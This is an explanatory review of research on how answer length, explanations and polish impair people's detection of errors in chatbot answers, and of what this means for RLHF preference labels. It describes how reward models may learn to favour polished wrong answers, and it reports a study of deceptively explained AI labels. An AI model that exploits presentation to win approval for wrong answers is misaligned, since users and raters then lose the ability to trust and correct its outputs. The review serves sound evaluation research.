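# How answer length, formatting and tone impair human detection of model errors

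## How is a missed error measured, and why might presentation cause one?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent answers whether or not the answers are correct. Error detection is a person's success in recognising that such an answer, or a step in it, is wrong. Researchers study it because people act on these answers and AI companies use people's judgements of them to train later models. Some of this research examines presentation, which means an answer's length, layout, wording and tone, all of which can change while its claims stay the same.

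An invented case shows what can vary. Someone asks where a price ends up if it rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. A plain wrong answer would be: "Back where it started. The rise and the fall cancel out." A polished version might look like this:

> **Net change: 0%**
>
> - **Increase:** +20%
> - **Decrease:** −20%
>
> Because the two movements offset each other, the price returns to its original level.

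Both versions are wrong. A price of 100 that rises 20% and then falls 20% ends at 96, because the fall is 20% of 120, or 24. The polished version adds a heading, a list, a more formal tone and about twice as many words, but no new claims. If readers catch the mistake less often in the polished version, presentation is the cause. Real experiments seldom isolate presentation this well, because longer answers usually include extra reasons, which are new claims.

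### From one reader's judgement to a trained model

A user who believes the pricing answer makes one bad decision, but paid raters' mistakes have wider effects. AI companies hire raters to compare answers, often two at a time, and record each rater's choice of the better answer as a preference label. Companies also collect these labels from ordinary users who vote between answers.

Companies use the labels for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a separate reward model to give each answer to a question a numerical score, so that the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. The chatbot then answers many new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes the chatbot more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score highly. No person reads most of these answers. Companies combine RLHF with other methods,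 some of which check answers against a known solution, but in RLHF the only information about whether an answer is correct comes from what raters noticed.

If polish makes errors harder to see, raters will miss some of them and prefer polished wrong answers to plain right ones. A reward model trained on those labels can then learn to give polished answers higher scores.

### Accepting more answers, or telling them apart less well

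Suppose one group of readers judges 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, all in plain form, and accepts 70 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones. The false acceptance rate (some papers call it the false positive rate) is the share of wrong answers that people judge to be right, which here is 40%. A second group sees the same answers with one kind of polish, A, and accepts 80 right and 52 wrong. A third group sees them with a different kind of polish, B, and accepts 70 right and 55 wrong. The numbers are invented, but real studies produce patterns like both.

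Polish A and polish B increase false acceptance by similar amounts. Readers of polish A also accept more right answers, because they have become more willing to call any answer correct. This is acceptance bias. Readers of polish B accept more wrong answers but no more right ones, so they have lost discrimination, which is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones regardless of how willing they are to accept answers in general.

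The usual measure of discrimination for yes-or-no judgements is d′ ("d-prime"), which comes from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false acceptances)

Hits are the share of right answers that readers accept. In the model behind the formula, every answer gives the reader some impression of correctness. These impressions follow a bell curve for right answers and another, with a lower average, for wrong ones. The reader accepts any answer whose impression is above a personal threshold. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Subtracting the two positions cancels the threshold and leaves the distance between the curves. For the plain answers, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(40%) is −0.25, so d′ is 0.78. A reader who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones has a d′ of 0.

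| Version | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | d′ | Wrong share of accepted answers, if half are wrong | The same, if 1 in 20 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70 | 40 | 0.78 | 36% | 2.9% |
| Polish A | 80 | 52 | 0.79 | 39% | 3.3% |
| Polish B | 70 | 55 | 0.40 | 44% | 4.0% |

The distinction matters most when choosing a remedy. Suppose a warning makes readers stricter, so that they again accept only 40 of the wrong answers. With polish A, they would still accept about 70 of the right ones, the same as readers of the plain answers, so the warning undoes the harm completely. With polish B, they would accept only about 56, so the warning replaces missed errors with needless rejections. This happens because a stricter threshold cannot replace information that the reader never picked up. Polish B needs a remedy that restores that information, such as a way to check a step or see a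 source.

Acceptance bias can also favour disbelief. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles on how people judge news, with 194,438 participants. People distinguished true from false news well, rating true news as more accurate by 1.12 standard deviations. But they were better at judging false news to be false than true news to be true, by 0.32 standard deviations. Measuring only how much false news people believed would not have revealed this bias, or the risk that making readers warier could lead them to reject more true news.

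When readers give a graded rating instead of a yes or no, researchers often use the area under the curve, or AUC. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) defines AUC as the chance that a reader was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. If the bell curves behind d′ have equal width, the plain answers and polish A correspond to an AUC of about 0.71, and polish B to about 0.61. If the widths differ, d′ can change even when only the threshold has moved, which is a good reason to collect graded ratings.

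Calibration error is a different quantity. It compares stated confidence with the actual rate of success. Researchers sort the judgements into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_bin / N) × |average confidence in bin − share correct in bin|

If a reader gives 90% confidence to a batch of answers and 60% of them are right, the gap is 30 points. The formula drops the sign, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Good calibration also doesn't imply good discrimination, which is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. When half the answers are wrong, someone who states 50% every time has zero calibration error but an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance. Steyvers and colleagues found that their participants did poorly on both calibration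 and discrimination.

A recent experiment shows how much the choice of measure matters. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were mostly too hard for them, each with an answer from the model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. Readers who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. These figures were 74.0% and 58.0% with an added argument for the answer, 75.0% and 54.0% with the model's raw reasoning, and 67.7% and 46.9% with arguments on both sides.

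Converted to d′, the paper's percentages give 0.16 for the bare answer, 0.44 for the one-sided argument, 0.54 for the two-sided format and 0.57 for the raw reasoning. Discrimination was better with every added text, although the authors conclude that only the two-sided format improved it and that the others merely persuaded. The one-sided argument and the reasoning did also raise acceptance. But only 25 people saw each format, and each judged eight problems, so the standard error of each d′ is near 0.18 and even the gap between 0.16 and 0.57 could be chance.

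A pure acceptance shift can do the same damage as lost discrimination in one setting, where a rater compares two answers. The rater has no threshold to move and, we assume, simply picks the answer that seems more correct. If both answers have polish A, its effects on how correct they seem cancel out, and the rater picks the right answer about 71% of the time, as with two plain answers. On the same bell-curve assumptions, the rater picks the right answer only about 63% of the time if just the wrong answer has the polish, and 78% of the time if just the right answer has it. A change that seems harmless to discrimination when every answer receives it can therefore still distort preference labels if some answers have more of it than others.

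### How often the model errs

The last two columns of the table use the same readers and the same false acceptance rates, and differ only in how many of the answers are wrong. With polish A, when half the answers are wrong, readers accept 52 wrong answers for every 80 right ones, so 39% of the answers they accept are wrong. When one answer in twenty is wrong, out of 1,000 answers they accept 26 of the 50 wrong ones and 760 of the 950 right ones, so about 3% of the answers they accept are wrong.

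Whether polish A is harmful on balance also depends on how rare errors are. Over those 1,000 answers, plain readers miss 20 errors and reject 285 correct answers, for a total of 305 mistakes. Readers of polish A miss 26 errors but reject only 190 correct answers, for a total of 216. Polish A is still harmful on balance if a missed error does more harm than about sixteen needless rejections, which could easily be true in medicine but probably not in casual trivia.

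Laboratory studies mostly use high error rates. Palod and colleagues deliberately included four wrong answers among eight, because with a near-perfect model, a reader who trusts everything is nearly always right and no format could do noticeably better than another. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of the models' confidence, and the three models they used were wrong on 37% to 50% of them. A high error rate is also more practical, because at one error in twenty, an experimenter would need to show each participant 80 answers to include four errors.

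The design is sound, but it limits which results carry over to ordinary use. The share of accepted answers that are wrong does not carry over, because it depends on the mix of right and wrong answers the experimenter chose. Palod and colleagues call this share "false trust", and in their data it fell from 47.3% for the bare answer to 43.9% with the one-sided argument. Over the same comparison, the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that readers accepted, rose from 54.2% to 58.0%. False trust still fell because readers also accepted many more right answers.

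False acceptance rates and d′ carry over better from the laboratory to everyday use, since researchers compute them from right and wrong answers separately. But people who keep seeing errors in an experiment are probably more suspicious than people whose chatbot has been right all week, so a laboratory false acceptance rate may well be too low for everyday use. The difference between two formats within one experiment is safer to rely on than the rate itself.

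### Ease of reading

Processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information, is the oldest explanation in the experimental literature for why layout or wording might affect judgements of truth. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2020) lists sources of fluency such as the contrast between text and background, legible handwriting, the print font, clear audio and a familiar accent. None of these has any bearing on whether a statement is true. *The Moses illusion*, a paper on the errors people overlook in questions, describes a proposed mechanism in which text that is easy to process feels familiar, and people are more likely to accept familiar statements as true.

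Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested this with statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements about cities and countries on a white screen, some in easy-to-read blue or red and others in harder-to-read green, yellow or light blue. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true at chance level and the easier ones significantly more often than chance. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations.

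The effect of colour contrast on truth judgments may be smaller than earlier experiments suggested. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them truer. When they combined their data with the published experiments, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought. This is a reason not to rely heavily on the colour experiments to explain missed errors in AI answers, and a clean font probably isn't what makes a wrong answer convincing.

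Repetition, another source of fluency, has much firmer support. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the excess of positive results among small studies, they found that people judge repeated statements truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations. The effect did not differ reliably between true and false statements, which fits polish A, where people accept more statements but show little sign of being worse at telling true from false. The effect also did not depend on the proportion of true statements in the experiment, which is mildly reassuring for studies that plant many errors. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026), an analysis of response times, likewise attributes part of the effect to a bias towards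 answering "true", alongside faster reading and a quicker build-up of evidence.

A polished answer often states its conclusion in a heading and again in a closing line, and this repetition could make the conclusion seem truer. That is an extrapolation, because in the typical experiment people see a statement in one phase and judge it in a later one. The effect also depends heavily on what people do when they first see a statement. It was about 0.10 when experimenters asked them to judge the statement's truth at that point, and more than 0.40 when they just read it or did an unrelated task. A rater whose job is to look for errors may therefore be better protected than a user reading for the gist.

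Hard-to-read fonts slow people down slightly but don't make them reason better. A 2007 experiment had suggested otherwise, because people did much better on three short problems with tempting wrong answers when the font was hard to read. The result became popular, but *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined the original data with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no benefit, whatever the readers' ability or the setting. On average, people solved 1.43 of the 3 problems in the easy font and 1.42 in the hard one, according to *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (The Learning Scientists, 2016). This does not refute the link between ease of reading and judged truth, since solving a problem is a different task from judging a statement. It does rule out the easiest way to make readers more careful, which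 would be to make AI answers unpleasant to read.

### Length as a stand-in for strength

A second line of work, persuasion research from the 1980s, holds that people weigh arguments when they have the motive and knowledge to do so, and otherwise rely on cues. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, found that readers were swayed by the quality of the arguments when the issue affected them, and by the expertise of the source when it did not. In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo extended the idea to length, finding that readers who were not weighing the content agreed more with a message that had nine arguments than with one that had three.

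Nine arguments contain more content than three, so that comparison does not separate length from content. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler came closer to isolating length in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (1985). They gave 120 students an interview in which a speaker made three arguments, either strong or weak, against preserving the environment. The long arguments averaged about 160 words and the short ones about 70 to 80, but both gave essentially the same information, and students in a pretest rated them as similar in strength. The researchers had measured beforehand how many facts and experiences each student could recall about the topic.

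Students who could recall little moved further towards the speaker's view after the long version. Weak arguments took them to 5.86 on a 15-point scale when long and 4.21 when short. Students who could recall a lot reached 2.93 and 2.76, and were swayed by the strength of the arguments instead. Strong arguments were no more persuasive to the less knowledgeable group; if anything, weak ones persuaded them slightly more.

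This experiment is the closest to the situation of someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject. The pattern is worrying because readers who respond to length instead of argument quality become worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones, as well as easier to persuade. But the evidence is thin. Each combination of conditions had 8 to 14 students, the test of whether length affected the groups differently fell short of statistical significance, and the study measured opinions about a policy, not judgments of fact. An earlier paper, *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), points the other way. It found that six arguments persuaded people more than two only when they expected to discuss the topic later. The uninvolved readers, who should have relied on the number of arguments as a cue, ignored it and responded to how likeable the speaker was.

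### First impressions and the cost of checking

Students in the experiment by Wood and colleagues also rated the speaker as somewhat more expert when the message was long, though the extra words added no information. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the ratings of others. When a rating form asks for separate scores for clarity, helpfulness and correctness, a tidy layout that raises the clarity score may also raise the correctness score.

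In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators score answers from four chatbots over three rounds. The evaluators often conflated criteria that the form separated, such as correctness, relevance and consistency. All three evaluators were members of the research team, so the study is more useful for describing how this confusion happens than for estimating how common it is.

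The same evaluators relied more on surface features as the answers became denser and more burdensome to check. The time checking takes explains why. If one answer in twenty is wrong and each check takes five minutes, a reader who checks everything spends 100 minutes for each error found. Most people will not do that for a question about train times. Longer answers take even more time to check. Oliveira and colleagues asked the chatbots about bus passengers' rights after a delay and got replies of between 386 and 1,551 words, with no matching difference in quality. The longest reply had about four times as much text to verify as the shortest.

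If readers miss errors because checking takes too much effort, we would expect the pattern of polish B, since a reader who gives up checking loses the information that separates right answers from wrong ones. This distinguishes the effort of checking from fluency as a cause, even where the false acceptance rates are similar, and it suggests that making answers easier to check would help more than a general warning. Giving up can still be reasonable. In multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who overrode the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on those questions.

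### When polish is a fair signal

Judging an answer by its polish can also be reasonable. Wood and colleagues suggested that people learn to associate length with strength because, in their experience, strong arguments are often longer and more detailed. A human writer who takes care over the layout may also have taken care over the facts. Suppose half of all answers are wrong, and 80% of right answers are polished but only 40% of wrong ones are. Then a polished answer is right two times in three, so polish is useful evidence.

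A language model can polish a wrong answer as easily as a right one. If 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong answers are polished, a polished answer is right half the time, like any other. Real models probably lie somewhere between these cases, and where they lie may vary by model and subject. So a study has to establish both that readers respond to presentation and how well presentation tracked correctness in the answers they saw. Readers can, at least in principle, change the rule they apply. Ye and colleagues describe experiments in which people learned to associate ease with falsehood, and the effect of repetition on judged truth reversed.

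## Do longer answers and added explanations hide errors?

An answer can be longer because it uses more words to make the same claims, or because it adds reasons, steps and examples. Real model answers usually do some of both, so few experiments test length alone. Several experiments give readers more text alongside an answer without changing whether the answer is correct. In most of them, readers became more willing to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. There is much less evidence that the extra text made readers worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and some evidence that it made them better.

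### One answer at three lengths

Steyvers and colleagues ran the most direct test. They showed each of 301 participants 40 answers, either to multiple-choice exam questions or to short trivia questions, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The answers came with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all of which are now old. Of the participants, 122 read the models' default explanations, and the other 179 read versions that varied in length and stated confidence.

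For the 179, the researchers had the models present each answer in nine ways. Each version opened with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Versions with no explanation were about nine words long. The short versions had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and the long ones 64 to 115. Each participant saw a given question only once, in one of the nine versions.

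Participants rated answers as more likely to be right with a short explanation than with none, and more likely still with a long one. The evidence for both increases was strong, with Bayes factors of more than 100 and of 25. (A Bayes factor of 25 means that the data fit a difference 25 times better than no difference.) But long explanations didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC, which measures this ability, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5 is guessing, and the Bayes factor favoured no difference by about four to one.

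This looks like acceptance bias. It is a weak test of whether length also makes readers worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, because these readers could barely do so anyway. Most of them lacked the knowledge to answer the questions themselves. The researchers also assigned the statements of confidence without regard to correctness, which probably added noise to the ratings. Participants who read the default explanations did slightly better, with AUCs of about 0.59 to 0.60. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did not do reliably better than the rest.

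The long and short explanations also differed in content. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, and the correct answer was that they then have the same velocity. GPT-3.5's long, "somewhat sure" explanation repeats that point five times in slightly different words, and repetition can make a claim seem truer. Its short, "not sure" explanation ends with a different answer. Some of the gap in confidence between short and long texts may therefore come from what they claimed.

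The opening statement of confidence also strongly influenced readers, and unlike length it could be made informative. The probabilities that a language model assigns to possible answers separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Steyvers and colleagues therefore simulated a chatbot whose wording matches its internal confidence, using two thresholds for each model. For GPT-3.5, they assigned "not sure" to confidence of up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" to confidence between 0.65 and 0.75, and "sure" to anything higher. They then kept only the ratings where the participant had happened to see the matching wording, regardless of length.

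| Model | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of readers, default explanations | AUC of readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Calibration error also fell, for example from 0.26 to 0.15 with GPT-3.5. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same ratings. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65, still better than 0.59. No participant used a chatbot that worked this way. The matched wording helped readers recognise doubtful answers, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because they did not know the right answer.

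Still, a few words that varied with the model's chance of being right helped readers more than a hundred words that did not. Added text can help readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if it reads differently when the answer is wrong.

### Is there a best length?

A newer experiment suggests that readers catch most errors in texts of medium length. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 professionals 15 items from a critical-thinking test, each with an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion from GPT-5. Participants had to say whether each output was correct. Eight outputs were correct, and in the other seven the researchers planted an error by changing the conclusion but not the reasoning. They sorted the outputs into three groups by word count.

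| Length | Wrong outputs judged correctly (95% interval) | Right outputs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% |

Friedman and colleagues conclude that medium length may be a "sweet spot", but the design cannot support this. There were only seven wrong outputs, two or three at each length, and each output appeared at only one length. If one of the medium outputs happened to contain an obvious error, the medium group would do best even if length had no effect. The intervals are wide, and the medium one overlaps both of the others. They should probably be wider still, because the statistical model accounted for differences in difficulty between questions but not differences in ability between participants.

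The experiment also provides little evidence about long answers, since its longest output had 150 words. Participants did slightly better with long outputs than with short ones, both when the output was right and when it was wrong, so the results, taken at face value, do not show that length does harm. To find the best length, researchers would need to write each item at every length with the same error in it, and show the versions to different people.

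### From a bare verdict to an explained one

Most of the evidence on added text concerns explanations. In an early study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers, 16 in each of five conditions, to judge whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. GPT-3.5 said whether each claim was true and explained why, and it was right about 78% of them.

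Overall, people judged 74% of claims correctly with an explanation and 59% without help. Reading ten passages from Wikipedia worked about as well, at 73%, but took two and a half minutes per claim instead of one. When the explanation was wrong, though, accuracy fell to 35%, compared with 49% for people who judged the same claims without help and 54% for those who read the passages. People spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on those with right ones, which suggests that they rarely examined the wrong ones more closely.

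The drop from 49% to 35% has a standard error of about 8 points, so its size is uncertain. Si and colleagues also didn't show anyone the model's verdict without its explanation, so some of the people who followed a wrong explanation might have followed the verdict alone just as readily.

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations make an AI system's wrong labels more persuasive. About 590 of the study's 1,192 participants rated how true news headlines were, on a scale from 1 to 5, before and after an AI system labelled each headline true or false. Some participants saw only the label, and others also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3. A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong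 label alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. The researchers had selected and filtered the explanations for quality, so an average wrong explanation may be less convincing.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on ordinary answers. In its experiment, 308 people answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half included an explanation of up to 180 words written by GPT-4o, and half included links to sources. Each person saw every combination of correctness, explanation and links once.

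| Answer | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, no links | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation, no links | 78% | 83% |
| No explanation, links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Averaged over answers with and without links, an explanation raised agreement by about 9 points when the answer was right and 7 points when it was wrong. Explanations therefore increased acceptance almost equally for right and wrong answers. For wrong answers without links, the increase was about 5 points with a standard error of about 3, so that result alone could be due to chance.

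Participants agreed with wrong answers so often partly because of the questions. Kim and colleagues took them from books of surprising facts and kept only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Many participants therefore already held the same wrong belief as Theta, which is why they agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones. These rates may not apply to everyday use.

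Participants also rated how well each answer justified itself, on a scale from 1 to 7. Without links, explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51, so the ratings did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When a rating form asks for a separate score for the quality of the reasoning, that score may therefore contain little information about whether the reasoning is sound.

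An explanation also made participants less likely to write a follow-up question. When Theta gave a wrong answer with neither links nor an explanation, they wrote one 65% of the time, compared with 28% when it gave an explanation. The explanation added only about ten seconds to the average time they spent on a wrong answer, and about two seconds on a right one. Some may have skimmed it, and others may have spent less time puzzling over the answer than they would have without it.

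### Do explanations persuade without informing?

Palod and colleagues make the stronger claim that models' reasoning and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative". Besides the four groups already described, their experiment with hard exam problems had a fifth, also of 25 people, which read a summary of the model's reasoning. Several companies show users such a summary instead of the full text.

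We can work out the false acceptance rate from the accuracy and recall that the paper reports for each condition. Recall is the share of right answers that readers accepted. Since half the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of wrong answers that readers rejected, so:

false acceptance rate = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

For the bare answer, this is 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538, or 53%. The rates given earlier are listed directly in the paper and differ slightly from the ones below.

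To test the claim, the last column shows how many wrong answers readers of the bare answer would accept if they lowered their threshold enough to accept as many right answers as readers in each condition. If the added text only persuaded people, the last two columns should match.

| Text with the answer | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Wrong accepted if the text only persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
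| None | 61% | 53% | 53% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 57% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 70% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 68% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Readers who saw the full reasoning accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than readers who saw only the answer, but only 2 points more of the wrong ones. If the reasoning had only persuaded readers, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, they would have accepted about 70% of the wrong answers. The results for the one-sided argument also fell short of what pure persuasion predicts, but by less.

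These gaps are uncertain. Each condition had 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 7 points, or more if some people accept nearly everything. The largest difference in false acceptance, about 11 points between the one-sided argument and the two-sided format, could be due to chance. The predictions in the last column all depend on the same 25 people who saw the bare answer. If that group did unusually badly, every other format would look informative by comparison. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons.

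So the data do not settle whether reasoning and explanations inform readers. The best-supported change in the table is that readers accepted more right answers when they saw the full reasoning or the one-sided argument. Either persuasion or useful reasoning could have this effect.

Length does not account for the differences between formats, and what the text argued probably mattered more. The one-sided argument had the highest false acceptance rate, and the prompts limited it to 250 words. The two-sided text had the lowest rate, though it was allowed twice as many words, 250 for each side. The full reasoning had no such limit, and the example in the paper is several times as long as its summary.

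Readers were poor judges of whether the text had helped them. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the model reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. They said this of the actual reasoning only 57% of the time. Readers accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly when they found the reasoning helpful, compared with 36% and 67% when they did not. This comparison cannot show cause and effect, because confusing reasoning may have been more common when the answer was wrong, which would have made it a real clue to errors.

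Explanations may also help less when people can solve the problem themselves. Participants who said they immediately knew the answer judged 80% of bare answers correctly, compared with 64% when they saw the full reasoning and 62% when they saw arguments on both sides. Those who could not solve the problem did better with explanations, judging 47% of bare answers correctly, 59% with the full reasoning and 57% with arguments on both sides. The groups are too small to establish this pattern, but a long text could plausibly distract someone who could have checked the answer directly.

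Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that a model's explanations helped people predict how it would answer a variant of a question, but a predictable answer can still be wrong.

### Errors that an explanation gives away

An explanation can give readers a way to spot a wrong answer, because it may contradict itself. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, one question was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta wrongly answered yes, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions like this. Participants agreed with these wrong answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent and about 73% when there was no explanation.

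The researchers did not create the contradictions or vary them within a question, so the three questions may have been easier. But two other studies had similar results. In the study by Si and colleagues, about 41% of the readers who rejected a wrong explanation had noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, GPT-3.5 called a claim about a man's death and burial false and then gave facts that confirmed it. Danry and colleagues found that wrong explanations raised belief in false headlines less when their reasons did not logically support their conclusion.

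Readers still often miss contradictions of this kind. Seven in ten participants accepted Theta's answer even when its explanation undermined it. In the study by Friedman and colleagues, every planted error was a conclusion that did not follow from the reasoning above it, and participants missed between 46% and 75% of these errors, depending on length. Some participants noticed, and one wrote that "there is a switch at the end". Others apparently approved of the reasoning and assumed that the conclusion followed.

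Adding reasons to an answer makes it more convincing, but also creates more places where an error can show. Which effect is larger probably depends on the model. If newer models contradict themselves less often but still make mistakes, readers will lose one of their main clues to errors, and results from GPT-3.5 will overstate how much explanations now help readers catch them.

### Arguments for and against

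One response is to have the model give reasons against its answer as well as for it. Si and colleagues showed readers explanations of why a claim was true and why it was false. Readers' accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where the ordinary explanation had been wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on claims where it had been right.

We would expect both changes if readers had become less willing to follow the model. If we treat the ordinary explanation's verdict as the answer that readers accept or reject, d′ was about 0.74 with the ordinary explanation and 0.76 with both sides, so readers were hardly better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, d′ was also only slightly higher with both sides than with the one-sided argument. The two studies suggest that arguing both sides mainly makes readers less willing to accept the model's answers.

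A weak counterargument may not point to any actual mistake. Palod and colleagues give an example in which the model had solved an integral correctly. The counterargument lists errors that could occur in such a calculation, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or forgetting a factor of one half, but the model had made none of them. A reader who cannot do the calculation learns only that errors are possible, which is true of every answer.

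Stricter readers are an advantage only if the model is wrong often enough. Using the accuracies that Si and colleagues report, the ordinary explanation gives better results overall whenever the model is right more than 60% of the time:

0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) > 0.73p + 0.56(1 − p), which holds when p > 0.6

Suppose a model is right about 950 claims out of 1,000. At the same rates, if it argued both sides, readers would miss about 10 fewer of its errors but misjudge about 133 more of the claims it got right. That would be a poor default for a chatbot that is usually right, unless missed errors were extremely harmful or the counterarguments were noticeably weaker when the answer was correct. The GPT-3.5 texts did give some readers a clue to the correct answer, because the model sometimes failed to argue for the wrong side and gave the same verdict twice.

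### When checking time runs out

The experiments that varied length or explanations mostly prevented people from checking answers. Steyvers and colleagues told participants not to look up the trivia answers. Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants would struggle to verify. Kim and colleagues asked participants not to search the web, although participants could follow Theta's links. These restrictions isolate the effect of the text, but they also keep the experiments from measuring one of the most likely harms of a long answer, that readers run out of time to check it.

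Some results hint that explanations make people less likely to check sources and to catch errors. Participants who were given links clicked at least one for about 28% of answers without an explanation and 24% of answers with one, but this difference was not statistically significant. Si and colleagues found that when the model was wrong about a claim, people judged the claim correctly 54% of the time after reading only the Wikipedia passages, and 43% of the time when they also saw the model's explanation. That difference could also be due to chance.

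Programmers can miss errors in answers even when they are free to check them. In an early study, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) collected GPT-3.5's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. They found mistakes in 52% of the answers and judged 77% wordier than necessary. Twelve programmers then compared some of these answers with human ones. They could search the web and run the code, and all of them tested part of at least one answer, but they still failed to identify wrong answers 39% of the time.

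Seven of the twelve participants said that thorough, readable and seemingly insightful explanations had misled them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. People are not always right about why they made a mistake, and Kabir and colleagues did not vary the length of the answers. Length may even have been a weak sign of quality in their sample, because the model's answers to popular questions were both wordier and less often wrong than its answers to obscure ones.

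This example uses invented numbers to show how a reader with limited time could miss more errors in a longer answer. The reader has five minutes and needs 30 seconds to check each claim, so they can check ten. We assume that they pick claims at random and that every check is correct.

| Illustration: five minutes of checking | Answer with 10 claims | Answer with 30 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims checked | 100% | 33% |
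| Time needed to check everything | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Chance of finding the error, if one claim is wrong | 100% | 33% |
| Chance of finding at least one error, if one claim in ten is wrong | 100% | 72% |

The last two rows differ because a longer answer may contain more errors. If the 30-claim answer has three, the reader will probably find one of them, which is enough to reject the answer as a whole. But a reader who wants to correct the answer and use it will still miss two of the three errors on average.

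Real readers can do better than this by first checking the claims that the conclusion depends on, but they can also do worse because finding those claims takes time and some checks fail. Repeated claims add little to check if the reader notices the repetition. Programs may be easier to check than prose because one automated test can cover many lines.

The illustration matters most for reports, large programs and other outputs far longer than the texts in these experiments. Friedman and colleagues used texts of at most 150 words and Kim and colleagues at most 180, while Steyvers and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to longer answers. A reader who accepts any answer in which five minutes of checking finds no error would accept every correct answer of either length. If each wrong answer contains one false claim, the same reader would reject all the wrong 10-claim answers but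 accept two-thirds of the wrong 30-claim ones, and so would be worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones when the answers are longer.

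## Do headings, lists, citations and a finished look hide errors?

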